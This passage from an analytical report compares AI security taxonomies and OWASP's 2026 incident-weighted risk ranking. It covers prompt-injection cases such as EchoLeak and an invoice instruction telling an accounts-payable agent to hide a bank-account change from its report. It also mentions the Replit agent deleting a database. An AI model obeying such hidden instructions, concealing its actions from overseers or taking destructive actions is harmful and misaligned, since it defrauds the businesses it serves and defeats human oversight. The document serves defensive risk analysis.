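| OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System | A method of rating severity | How to compare the risk with others |

Invicti calls all nine frameworks external, although three are OWASP's own. The nine do not include Microsoft's failure modes, the six-agency guidance or MIT's repository. A company that relies on one of these schemes has to do its own matching and will face the same choices as in the incident table.

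Chaining crosswalks adds another source of error. OWASP's misinformation category could reasonably match both confabulation and human-AI configuration (which includes excessive trust) in NIST AI 600-1. But a program that treated each match as an equivalence would conclude that confabulation and excessive trust were the same risk. A company could then train its staff to be more sceptical and mark both as dealt with, even though the training would not stop an unsupervised agent from inventing order numbers.

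OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is much larger, linking 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including standards from NIST and ISO and the EU's AI Act. The open-source resource, released in September, is for companies that have to show which safeguards address which risks. A match therefore directs the reader from a vulnerability to controls that may help with it.

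Some of the 51 vulnerabilities listed describe the same problem. Sensitive data leakage, for example, appears in both OWASP's LLM Top 10 and its data-security list. One input filter might also count as a control for both prompt injection and goal hijack. A manager can therefore tell little about the company's remaining exposure from the fact that it has controls for 40 of the 51, because the other 11 could be near-duplicates of entries it has covered or could include its most serious weakness.

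Matching list A to list B shows which entries in A have no counterpart in B, but it can miss entries in B that have no counterpart in A. OWASP avoided this by matching its agentic Top 10 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in both directions. It found eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, particularly for agent identity and containing agents while they run. Knowing about these gaps is probably more useful to a company certified under AIUC-1 than knowing about the matches.

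### What SingGuard-NSFA covers and misses

A few publishers have counted how much of another taxonomy theirs covers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, presents a taxonomy and a guardrail, a model that checks text for threats before an agent acts (NSFA stands for "Not-Secure-For-Agents"). The taxonomy has 185 risk variants in seven domains, five for requests to an agent and two for the agent's responses.

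Ant Group's researchers compared these with three OWASP lists and named the OWASP entries that these covered. Removing those entries from the full lists leaves the ones that were missed. The LLM codes here follow the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list.

| OWASP list | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | 8 of 10 (80%) | Supply chain (LLM03); misinformation (LLM09) |
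| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 (47%) | Cascading hallucination attacks (T5); misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7); repudiation and untraceability (T8); overwhelming human reviewers (T10); poisoned communication between agents (T12); rogue agents in multi-agent systems (T13); human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14); insecure protocols between agents (T16); supply chain compromise (T17) |
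| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 (60%) | Supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04); insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07); cascading failures (ASI08); rogue agents (ASI10) |

The misses follow from a deliberate limit. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes only risks that a guardrail can detect in a single turn of text, meaning one request or one response by itself. This keeps the guardrail fast and easy to install, because it doesn't have to remember a conversation or observe the rest of the system. Ant Group's researchers give three groups of risks that fall outside the limit:

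- **Risks of multi-agent systems**, such as cascading failures. Each message in a cascade may look normal, and the problem appears only when someone follows it from agent to agent.
- **Architecture and governance**, such as audit logs and the integrity of the supply chain. No message to an agent reveals that its owner keeps poor logs.
- **Limits of the model**, such as misinformation caused by hallucination. A guardrail that reads "the supplier gives a 5% discount" cannot tell whether it is true without the supplier's terms.

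Overwhelming human reviewers (T10) does not fit neatly into any of the three, but the single-turn limit still explains why *SingGuard-NSFA* misses it. An attacker can send a reviewer so many approval requests that the reviewer stops reading them, though each request looks reasonable on its own.

The three percentages also count some gaps more than once. *SingGuard-NSFA* covers 22 of the 37 entries and misses 15, but the 15 come down to about seven subjects:

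| Subject | Missed entries |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | LLM03, T17, ASI04 |
| False information and how it spreads | LLM09, T5, ASI08 |
| Misaligned or rogue agents | T7, T13, ASI10 |
| Messages between agents | T12, T16, ASI07 |
| People who exploit trust between agents | T14 |
| Missing records of what an agent did | T8 |
| Too many decisions for human reviewers | T10 |

This grouping is debatable, since cascading failures don't always begin with false information. But almost any sensible grouping would reduce the 15, because OWASP wrote three lists about related systems. One limit in the guardrail's design therefore lowers all three scores.

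### Coverage of a category and coverage of an incident

A guardrail can cover a category of risk and still miss a particular incident. Ant Group's researchers use EchoLeak as one example of why agents need protection, and they count prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and goal hijack as covered. But their first check examines the user's request, and the user in EchoLeak asked an innocent question. The second check examines the agent's response. Its category for leaks concerns passwords, keys and similar secrets, so an answer containing an ordinary confidential document might pass. To be reasonably confident of stopping the attack, the company using the guardrail would also have to run the request check on every email that Copilot retrieved.

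OWASP files the Replit deletion under rogue agents, a category *SingGuard-NSFA* does not cover. But *SingGuard-NSFA*'s category for hazardous responses includes dangerous commands, so the guardrail could flag the command that deleted the database without any information about why the agent issued it. The guardrail may catch this deletion more easily than the previous incident, even though that incident falls in a category it covers.

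Ant Group also counts resource overload and unbounded consumption as covered, through a category for requests "designed to trigger runaway execution". The furniture maker's agent paid the timber supplier eleven times because the bank was slow. There was no such request to detect, and each payment instruction looked normal by itself. In general, the covered categories are more reliable for attacks than for accidents with the same result.

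Coverage ratings can also become outdated quickly. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated several frameworks on seven dimensions and gave their own a "yes" on all seven. They gave OWASP a "no" for threats that use images, sound and other media, but OWASP's prompt injection category has covered these since August 2026. They also gave MITRE ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, two months before MITRE added more techniques for attacking agents. A reader who used the Cisco ratings in late 2026 would underestimate what OWASP and MITRE ATLAS cover.

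### When overlap is harmless

Overlap is harmless when each label describes a different aspect of the incident, as EchoLeak's labels do. A company that records each aspect in a separate field of its incident log can count incidents by any one field without mixing it up with the others.

*SingGuard-NSFA* separates attack techniques from attackers' goals. One of its five request domains, prompt injection and jailbreak, describes a technique. The other four describe goals, such as stealing information or exhausting resources. An analyst can give the same request a label of each kind, and both labels add information.

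The Cisco framework also separates techniques from objectives, but it lists each technique under one objective, such as direct prompt injection under goal hijacking. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several objectives. If an attacker used direct injection to steal a customer list, an analyst who followed the numbering alone would record the objective as goal hijacking and omit the theft. To include the theft, the analyst has to record the objective separately from the technique.

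OWASP sometimes makes categories overlap on purpose. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition treats hidden context exposure as amplifying other risks. Leaked tool descriptions show an attacker what an agent can do, and leaked instructions make it easier to write an injection that works. If the leaked text contains a password, the event is also sensitive information disclosure. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also reports that OWASP sees the risks as increasingly overlapping. This overlap is harmless to developers because they use the list to find weaknesses, not to count them.

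### When overlap misleads

Double counting is the most obvious harm. Suppose the furniture maker records 40 incidents in a year, 10 injections and 30 hallucinations. Its security team labels every injection as both prompt injection and goal hijack, but labels each hallucination only as misinformation. Attacks then account for 20 of the 50 labels (40%), though they were only 25% of the incidents. A board that divided its budget by label count would spend too much on attacks, and the error would grow with every new attack category the team adopted.

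Codes can also change meaning between editions of the same list. OWASP's round-up for early 2026 used the 2025 LLM list, in which LLM06 means excessive agency. Its third-quarter round-up used the 2026 edition, in which LLM06 means unbounded consumption and excessive agency has become LLM03, previously the code for supply chain. Anyone who combined the two round-ups by code alone would group incidents involving agents with too much power with those involving large computing bills. Including the year in each code, as OWASP does in its full titles, prevents this mistake.

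Unclear ownership is harder to fix. At a typical company, the Replit deletion could go to the team that tests model quality (as a hallucination), the team that watches for intruders (as a rogue agent) or the team that runs the databases (as excessive agency), and each could have a good reason to leave it to another. Because all three labels are accurate, a better definition would not settle who should act. The company has to decide that separately, for instance by making the owner of the failed safeguard responsible for the repair.

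The right label can also depend on whose risk it is. According to Claw Times, OWASP's round-up includes an incident in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP classifies this under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. Disclosure describes the agencies' loss, but excessive agency is a poor description of their risk because the attackers were using the AI and gave it the powers they wanted it to have. A government department that copied all three labels into its risk register might restrict its own AI agents in response to an attack that did not involve them.

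### Risks with no counterpart

Some risks have a category in one taxonomy and no close equivalent in another. The gaps are largest for mistakes that involve no attacker and for problems that span more than one system.

| Risk | Where it has a category | Where it has no clear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate agents that each work correctly | None of the ten schemes | All ten |
| An accidental loop that stays inside one agent | OWASP's LLM Top 10, as unbounded consumption | OWASP's agentic Top 10; MITRE ATLAS; NIST AI 100-2 |
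| An invented record that no other agent uses | OWASP's LLM Top 10; Microsoft; NIST AI 600-1 | OWASP's agentic Top 10; MITRE ATLAS; NIST AI 100-2 |
| Actions that nobody can trace | OWASP's threats document (T8); the six agencies' accountability risks | Both OWASP Top 10s |
| Worse service for some customers, without instructions to provide it | Microsoft, as a safety failure | Both OWASP Top 10s; MITRE ATLAS; NIST AI 100-2 |
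| Environmental damage from AI | NIST AI 600-1 | Both OWASP Top 10s; MITRE ATLAS; NIST AI 100-2 |

Some of these gaps are reasonable, since an entry for environmental damage would not make ATLAS better at describing attacks. The gap for untraceable actions is more serious, because an investigator needs good records to classify any of the other risks. A company that used only OWASP's two Top 10s could address all 20 entries and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did.

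Duplicate agents are the clearest example of a risk without its own category, though OWASP's data-security list partly covers them. Claw Times reports that the list's 21 issues include unapproved data flows caused by shadow AI. That issue would apply if the contractor's forgotten copy of the accounts-payable agent sent ledger data to an outside service, but not if the copy kept the data inside the company and paid every invoice a second time.

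A crosswalk cannot reveal this gap because it only has rows for risks already in one of its source lists. The furniture maker could match every OWASP entry to a control in all 25 frameworks, leaving no empty cells, while two agents kept paying the same suppliers.

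## What do incident records show about injection and hallucination?

A crosswalk does not show how often the risks it lists occur. For that, a company needs an incident corpus, which is a collection of recorded failures or vulnerabilities. In 2026 OWASP used one for the first time to help rank its Top 10 for LLM applications. The incident records conflicted with the practitioners' vote on both prompt injection and misinformation (OWASP's category for hallucination).

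### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions ranked risks by vote alone, according to Respan (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a company that sells testing for AI agents. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. The project worked in three steps:

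1. **Collection.** It gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harms caused by AI.
2. **Classification.** It built classifiers, programs that read each record and sort it by type of risk. They found enough detail to sort 6,639 records, or 86%.
3. **Weighting.** It gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident records one quarter.

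The project leaders kept the vote dominant because they regard the list as a consensus product and feared that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They say that the data, with a quarter of the weight, can move an entry by "a tier" where it differs widely from the vote, but cannot rewrite the list.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it was near the top in the incident records, and it finished seventh overall. Invicti calls misinformation's gap between votes and incidents the widest on the list, "and in the dangerous direction", because practitioners underestimated the risk.

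Accounts differ on where the vote and the records agreed most. Invicti says sensitive information disclosure is the only entry on which the two "fully agree", but later in the same article says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also chooses excessive agency in OWASP's announcement of the list (2026). Both descriptions could be right, because disclosure may have ranked the same in both, while for excessive agency, as Respan puts it, vote and evidence pointed in the same direction.

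### Errors in accounts of the new ranking

Several accounts of the list contain mistakes that would mislead a company using them to set priorities. Unbounded consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth, but Invicti says the biggest climb was excessive agency's, from sixth to third. Misinformation is now seventh, but ReversingLabs lists it sixth and puts unbounded consumption seventh.

The table in Cyber Security News differs from the official order in seven of the ten places. SC Media's article, produced with OWASP, gives the official order.

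| Category | Change since 2025 | Official place | Place in Cyber Security News's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | None | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Up 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Down 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Data and model poisoning | Down 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | Up 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | Up 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Hidden context exposure | Down 1 | 8 | 9 |
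| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Down 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Improper output handling | Down 5 | 10 | 6 |

The table also contradicts the article's text, which correctly reports that unbounded consumption rose four places and improper output handling fell to tenth. More seriously, the article explains that fall by claiming that prompt injections and data disclosures "now dominate incident records", but OWASP found the opposite for injection.

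*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, reports that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, more than a week after the new edition had appeared elsewhere on OWASP's site. Readers who relied on that page would have found misinformation ranked ninth and no incident data.

Even the correct rank changes are poor evidence of real-world changes between the two editions. The 2025 ranks came from a vote, while the 2026 ranks came from a new vote and a set of incidents, and OWASP widened several definitions in between. A reader would have to compare the 2026 vote with the final 2026 ranking to isolate the effect of the incidents.

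### Does the formula put injection first?

A simple scoring system shows how strange injection's first place is. Suppose an entry gets 10 points for first place, 9 for second and so on, and none outside the top ten. Its final score is three-quarters of its vote points plus a quarter of its incident-record points. In this table, only injection's places come from published accounts. The others are guesses that fit the descriptions.

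| Category | Place in the vote | Place in the records | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | Outside the top ten | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 | 7.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 9 | 9.0 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 1 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 | 4.0 |

The system works well for misinformation, whose 4 points are what an entry ranked seventh on both lists would get. It fails for injection, which scores far below disclosure. Changing the guess about disclosure does not help much, because whichever category came second in the vote would get 6.75 points from the vote alone and would overtake injection if it ranked seventh or better in the incident records.

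OWASP may instead have combined scores, so that the size of a lead counted as well as the order. Let *V* be a category's score in the vote and *D* its score in the incident data, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Injection then beats disclosure if

0.75 × (*V*ᵢₙⱼ − *V*ᵈⁱˢ) > 0.25 × (*D*ᵈⁱˢ − *D*ᵢₙⱼ)

Injection's lead in the vote has to be more than a third of disclosure's lead in the incident data. If disclosure led by 60 points in the data, injection would need to lead by more than 20 points in the vote, which is large but believable for the best-known risk in the field.

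A large lead in the vote is a likelier explanation for injection's first place than editorial judgement by OWASP's leaders. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders wrote that the balance between vote and data determines every final rank. Invicti suggests editorial judgement when it describes the effect of companies' defences as the main reason injection kept the top place. But if the leaders' account is right, the argument about defences explains why injection did badly in the records and played no part in placing it first. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives the vote totals, which would settle the question.

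### How many injections were there?

Injection could miss the top ten only if OWASP's classifiers sorted incidents into at least 11 categories, one more than the list contains. The extra categories may have been candidates that OWASP considered and then merged. Respan lists four risks that OWASP added to existing entries because separate ones would have "splintered the list":

- attacks hidden in images or audio, which went into prompt injection
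- swapped model files, which went into supply chain
- sabotage during fine-tuning, which went into data and model poisoning
- insecure code written by AI assistants, which went into improper output handling

If the classifiers counted hidden instructions in images separately from other injections, the count for injection is low partly because of how OWASP defines the category.

The published figures also set an upper limit on that count. If each incident went into only one category, injection had at most 603 of the 6,639 incidents that OWASP could sort, or 9%. At least ten other categories each had as many incidents as injection or more, so injection's share can't exceed one eleventh of the total.

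OWASP could not sort the other 1,075 records. The tenth-place category had at most 663 incidents, so injection would be back in the top ten if all 1,075 were injections. Most of them probably were not, but injections may be overrepresented among them, because a company that reports leaked data can easily leave out how the attacker got it.

The accuracy of OWASP's classifiers is also unknown. Cemri and colleagues compared their classifier with human annotators before using it on a large collection of agent failures. A similar comparison for OWASP's classifiers would show whether they tend to miss injections when a record mainly describes the damage.

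### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it writes, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. On this view, the count understates a risk that companies spend a lot of money defending against.

The argument is easier to assess if one follows an attack from the attempt to the database. The number of recorded injections depends on five things:

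recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that become public × share labelled as injection

Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts in a year. If 2% succeed, companies notice half of those, a tenth of the noticed cases become public, and analysts label half of the public cases as injection, the database contains 50 injections. Better defences that halved the success rate would reduce this to 25. A labelling change that halved the share of public cases classed as injection would also reduce it to 25, even though attackers were succeeding as often as before.

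In principle, restricting what an agent can reach may prevent harm even when an injection fools the model. Dave Hayes of the identity-management company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Log entries stay inside the company, so such an injection would not appear in a public incident database.

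There is less reason to think that models themselves have become hard to attack with injection. At least some attacks succeeded against every model in the two large injection studies of 2026, Dziemian and colleagues' competition and *INFUSE*. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That is hard to reconcile with Invicti's conclusion that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working", unless controls outside the model provide nearly all the protection.

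Spending on defence also does not explain the difference between injection and disclosure. Companies have spent heavily on preventing data leaks for decades, yet disclosure still ranks high in the incident records, so heavy spending alone does not keep a risk out of them. Disclosure may rank high partly because employees and software leak data by accident, while an injection usually needs an attacker.

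The larger problem is that OWASP takes the low count of injection incidents as proof of strong defences, when it could have taken a high count as proof of danger. To test whether defences explain the low count, researchers would need evidence from outside the corpus, such as companies' logs of blocked attempts. They could also compare companies with and without good controls. If defences are the reason, injections should do much more damage at small firms that have bought agents but no protection. OWASP's data cover only about a year, so they cannot show whether injections became rarer as defences improved.

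### Injections recorded under another name

The way incidents are labelled may explain the incident records as much as defences do. EchoLeak, for example, was an injection that would have led to a disclosure, so an analyst limited to one label could reasonably choose either.

Suppose attackers use injection in 100 incidents. Of these, 60 leak data, 25 lead to a damaging action by an agent with too much power, and 15 have a result that no other category describes. If classifiers label each incident only by its result, they count 60 disclosures, 25 cases of excessive agency and 15 injections. If they label it by the attacker's method, or can give it several labels, they count 100 injections. How much of the injection count labelling explains therefore depends on whether OWASP's classifiers allowed more than one label per incident.

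A diagram in the OWASP document makes this explanation more likely. Eric describes it as arranging the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the centre contains three final impacts. Eric places hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, excessive agency and improper output handling in the middle ring. Prompt injection belongs in the outer ring, and the three impacts are presumably disclosure, misinformation and unbounded consumption.

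Public records usually start from damage, because people notice and report it. If this is true of OWASP's corpus, impacts should rank high in it and ways into a system should rank low. Disclosure and misinformation do rank high, and injection ranks low. Excessive agency fits less well, because it amplifies harm rather than being an impact itself, yet the records support its rise in the ranking. But people notice an agent's permissions when it deletes files, while an instruction hidden in white text in an invoice may leave no trace in an incident report.

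OWASP could check how much of the gap comes from labelling by classifying each of its existing records twice, by method and by result. If the count of injection rose sharply when records were classified by method, labelling would explain much of the gap, but if it stayed low, the defense effect would seem a more likely explanation.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Some injections never appear in any record, public or private. The fraudster who attacked the furniture maker's accounts-payable agent told it to leave the change of bank account out of its report. The company would see what looked like an ordinary payment to a supplier, and might learn of the fraud only when the real supplier complained. By then the clerk could easily blame a forged email or a typing error. Most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition required this kind of concealment, and participants succeeded thousands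 of times.

Good defences and undetected attacks both reduce the number of injections recorded in an incident database, so the low count doesn't show whether more companies are stopping injections or missing them. A company whose controls stop nearly every injection can keep them as they are, while one that fails to notice injections needs better logs.

### Why false answers are easier to count

Misinformation's high ranking in the records also has more than one explanation. OWASP attributes it to the harm wrong answers cause when people or software act on them.

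False answers are also unusually visible, since the person who receives one can post a screenshot. Air Canada's chatbot became a standard example because a customer sued and the case was public. A company that finds an attacker in its systems, however, has good reasons to keep the details quiet.

Incident counts also depend on how many products can fail in a given way. As Eric points out, a program that invents a passage in a summary needs no permissions or tools, and the harm is done once somebody believes it. Almost any product built on a language model, even a simple chatbot, can therefore produce misinformation, while excessive agency requires a model with some power to act. So misinformation could lead the count even if each product rarely causes harm. To estimate the risk for a single agent, a company would need a rate, such as incidents per million tasks, but a corpus of incidents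 doesn't record the total number of tasks.

OWASP's ranking is weak evidence about agents in particular because it covers models as components, and the published accounts do not separate incidents involving agents from those involving chatbots.

Counting incidents also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the furniture maker has 10 injections and 30 hallucinations in a year. Each injection sends £4,200 to a fraudster, and each hallucination wastes £50 worth of a clerk's time. There are three times as many hallucinations, but they cost £1,500 in total, while the injections cost £42,000. A single invented account number that sent a large payment to the wrong company would greatly increase the hallucination total. Voters can allow for severity when they rank risks, so the vote and the records may differ partly because they measure different things.

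### How the choice of database shapes the answer

Vulnerability databases, such as GitHub's database of security advisories, list which versions of a product contain a flaw and, usually, which version fixes it. Nobody would report an invented purchase-order number there, because it has no affected version and no fix. Harm databases instead record events that hurt someone, so a chatbot's false statement about a refund qualifies as readily as a data leak.

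OWASP used both vulnerability databases and a harm database, though Invicti mentions only the former. Vulnerability databases alone would contain very few misinformation incidents, so the category's high rank almost certainly depends on the harm database.

When records from vulnerability databases and a harm database are combined, the proportion from each can decide whether injection or misinformation ranks higher. In an invented example, misinformation makes up none of the vulnerability records and half of the harm records, while injection makes up 10% of the vulnerability records and 1% of the harm records. As the proportion of vulnerability records grows, injection's share of the total rises and misinformation's falls.

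| Share of the corpus from the harm database | Misinformation | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 20% | 6.4% |

Injection is almost twice as common as misinformation when a tenth of the corpus comes from the harm database, but misinformation is three times as common as injection when that share is four-tenths. The risks are the same in both rows, so a researcher would have to report each database separately to compare them fairly.

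Another difficulty is that a vulnerability record describes a flaw, not necessarily an incident. Researchers often report flaws before anyone has used them to cause harm, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. OWASP's leaders describe the corpus as a record of what has gone wrong, which is accurate for the harm database but too strong for many entries in the others. Grading each record the way MITRE ATLAS grades its techniques would show which flaws attackers had used.

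### The vote has a selection bias too

OWASP's contributors are mostly people who attack and defend AI systems for a living, and injection is the kind of problem they are paid to solve, so their votes are not a neutral standard for judging the databases. At many companies, a separate team that tests product quality handles false answers. A vote among accountants or customer-service managers might well have put misinformation near the top.

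Some contributors also work for companies that sell protection against attacks. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind when Wilson writes about the list. The project's sponsors include other security vendors. There is no evidence that any of them influenced the vote. Excessive agency had the clearest rise based on both the vote and the records, and companies can often reduce this risk without buying anything, by removing permissions.

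Given these biases, the incident records are a better reason to take hallucination seriously than to worry less about injection. A false answer enters a database only if it occurred and someone reported it, so a large number of them is evidence of a problem. A small number of recorded injections could mean that few succeed, that few are noticed, or that analysts classify them as something else.

### New reporting rules will change the records

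Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin points out that the law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent.

If an attacker exploited a flaw in the software behind the furniture maker's agent, the software's manufacturer might therefore have to report it. This law wouldn't require anyone to report that the agent had invented an order number, or that the furniture maker had given it too much access to the bank. If the new reports reach public databases, injection's share of the 2027 incident records could rise and misinformation's could fall, even if both happened as often as before.

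## What does the choice of taxonomy change in practice?

The furniture maker's accounts-payable agent has sent £4,200 to an account that does not belong to the timber supplier. A fraudster may have hidden an instruction in the invoice, or the invoice may have left out the bank details and the model may have filled in another supplier's. The company has to assign someone to investigate before it knows which happened, and the category it chooses for the incident largely determines who that is.

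### One wrong payment, two investigations

If the finance manager reports a prompt injection, the case goes to the security team, which looks for an attacker. The team extracts any hidden text from the invoice, searches the mailbox for other messages from the same sender, and checks whether the agent has stored the new account in its memory. If the manager reports a hallucination, the case goes to the product owner, who is responsible for the agent's performance. The product owner might compare the last 1,000 payments with the supplier records, calculate an error rate, and try to lower it with better instructions or a different model.

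The wrong label can lead either team to a reasonable but mistaken conclusion. If an injection is labeled a hallucination, the product owner may see one error in 1,000 payments and accept that rate, and the fraudster sends another invoice the next week. A security team investigating a hallucination labeled as an injection may find no hidden text and close the case as a false alarm, while the agent keeps filling blank fields with other suppliers' details.

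The company can avoid this by responding before it classifies the event. Whatever the cause, it should pause the agent, ask the bank to recall the money and save the records. OpenAI's enterprise guide defines an incident as any failure or misuse with an actual or plausible unauthorised effect, so the event counts under either explanation. The guide also recommends logging who started a task, the relevant context, the tool action and its destination, and the result.

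The saved context can often show what caused the payment. If it contains a hidden instruction to pay the new account, the payment resulted from prompt injection. If it links the account only to another supplier, the model made the mistake. If the invoice stated a false account number but gave the agent no instruction, the cause was ordinary invoice fraud, which could have deceived a clerk too.

### How a standard and a vendor divide the risks

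AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, separates security from quality in its requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes it as an attempt at a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used audit of how companies protect data. The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 49 controls under six headings, according to LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

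| | Prompt injection | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Security | Reliability |
| Prevention | Detect hostile input and filter input in real time | Detect and prevent false output |
| Outside testing | Based on a recognised taxonomy of attacks | At least every three months |
| Failure plan | For privacy and security breaches, with procedures for notification and remediation | For hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss, with procedures for remediation |

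Each failure plan must have accountable owners, so a certified company has to decide in advance who handles each kind of failure. But the hallucination plan covers only losses to customers. If the furniture maker bought its agent from a certified vendor, the vendor's plan would apply only if the £4,200 loss counted as substantial. If the furniture maker built the agent itself, the plan might not apply, since the company lost its own money.

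The boundary is also less clear for actions than for text. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC-1's reliability heading as covering hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls, but the security heading has its own control against unauthorised agent actions. A wrong payment could fall under either, so a company that gave each heading to a different team would have to decide which team was responsible for the payment tool.

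OpenAI's guide, published in August 2026, divides the risks differently. It lists eight classes of attack and failure, and pairs each with something for the company to verify:

| Class | What the company should verify |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Chains of actions stay within the task |
| Identity and delegation abuse | Authentication, permissions and revocation work |
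| Supply-chain compromise | Someone reviews new capabilities and updates |
| Context and memory poisoning | Stored text cannot silently redirect sensitive actions |
| Sensitive-data disclosure | Limits on data access and outside actions hold |
| Runaway or cascading execution | Execution and delegation have enforceable limits |
| Control and audit tampering | Controls still work, and the company can attribute actions |

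The last class is useful because neither OWASP Top 10 has a category for actions that nobody can trace. Hallucination has no class of its own, but the guide covers many of its effects indirectly by recommending limits that still apply when an agent is mistaken.

The guide also divides responsibility between the company and its supplier. When a supplier runs the agent platform, the supplier usually secures the service and keeps customers' data separate. The company decides what the agent may access and when the agent needs approval. Neither list of responsibilities includes the model's accuracy. That is understandable in a guide for security teams, but OpenAI also makes models and can do much more than its customers to reduce hallucination. A company that used this guide to plan its testing would need a separate plan for accuracy.

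### Which controls work whatever the cause?

Each label tends to suggest its own remedy, although some remedies work against several risks.

| Control | Label that usually suggests it | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Prompt injection | Injection | Attackers can reword the text |
| Grounding (having the model answer from trusted documents) | Hallucination | Hallucination | The model can still misread a document |
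| Verification against a trusted record | Hallucination | Any wrong value that the record contradicts | It needs a correct record |
| Least privilege | Excessive agency | All four risks | It allows mistakes within the task |
| Approval steps | Excessive agency | Any harmful action that a reviewer can recognise | Reviewers get tired or see too little |
| Spending limits | Unbounded consumption | Losses from any cause | They allow losses below the limit |
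| Inventory | Agent sprawl | Sprawl, and finding every agent an incident affects | It does not stop a known agent's mistakes |

Input filtering and grounding are the most specialised controls. Input filtering doesn't prevent hallucination when a legitimate invoice is missing an account number, because the invoice contains no malicious text to detect. Grounding does little against injection and can increase the risk, because every extra document the agent retrieves is another place where an attacker may have planted text.

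Verification is more useful than its usual label implies. Suppose the furniture maker's payment tool accepts only the account listed in a supplier register for the supplier on the purchase order, and the agent cannot edit the register. The tool would reject both the fraudster's account and another supplier's account, and no one would need to know why the agent had chosen it. The tool would not have stopped the eleven repeated payments to the timber supplier, because they all went to the right account.

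A company can judge whether a limit is tight enough by using what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The furniture maker requires approval for payments of £10,000 or more but doesn't limit the number of payments, so a faulty agent could make 100 payments of £9,900 and spend £990,000 without approval. A cap on total daily payments could limit its spending to £40,000 a day.

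The company should apply that cap at the bank, not in the agent's settings. The contractor's forgotten copy of the agent has its own credentials, and a limit in the official agent's settings would not affect it. OpenAI similarly recommends that companies place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

The guide also distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks. A supplier register that blocks a payment is enforced, while a second model that reviews payments and recommends a closer look is advisory. OpenAI says an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Human approval is enforced but depends on what the reviewer sees. A request such as "use banking tool?" gives a clerk almost no information, so OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected system and the destination.

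### When the model is wrong but nobody fooled it

In its 2026 list for LLM applications, quoted by Invicti, OWASP advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. This advice suits prompt injection well, since no model in the large published tests resisted every attack.

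Many containment measures also apply when a model is simply wrong. The supplier register and the daily cap work regardless of the cause. But containment is less effective against hallucination than against injection.

A company can often predict when prompt injection is possible, so it can follow David C's rule and reduce an agent's privileges while the agent reads a stranger's email. The company has no similar warning of hallucination, because a model can invent an account number even when every document it has been given is genuine.

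Containment also requires a chance to stop the harm after the model produces its output. A payment has to pass through a bank, which can refuse it. But when a chatbot tells a customer about a refund policy that does not exist, as Air Canada's did, the customer may rely on the answer straight away. A company could restrict the chatbot to approved wording, but then it would get little benefit from using a language model.

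Some errors also look like normal work. If the agent deducts a 5% discount that the timber supplier never offered, the resulting £3,990 payment is within every limit and goes to the right account for a genuine invoice.

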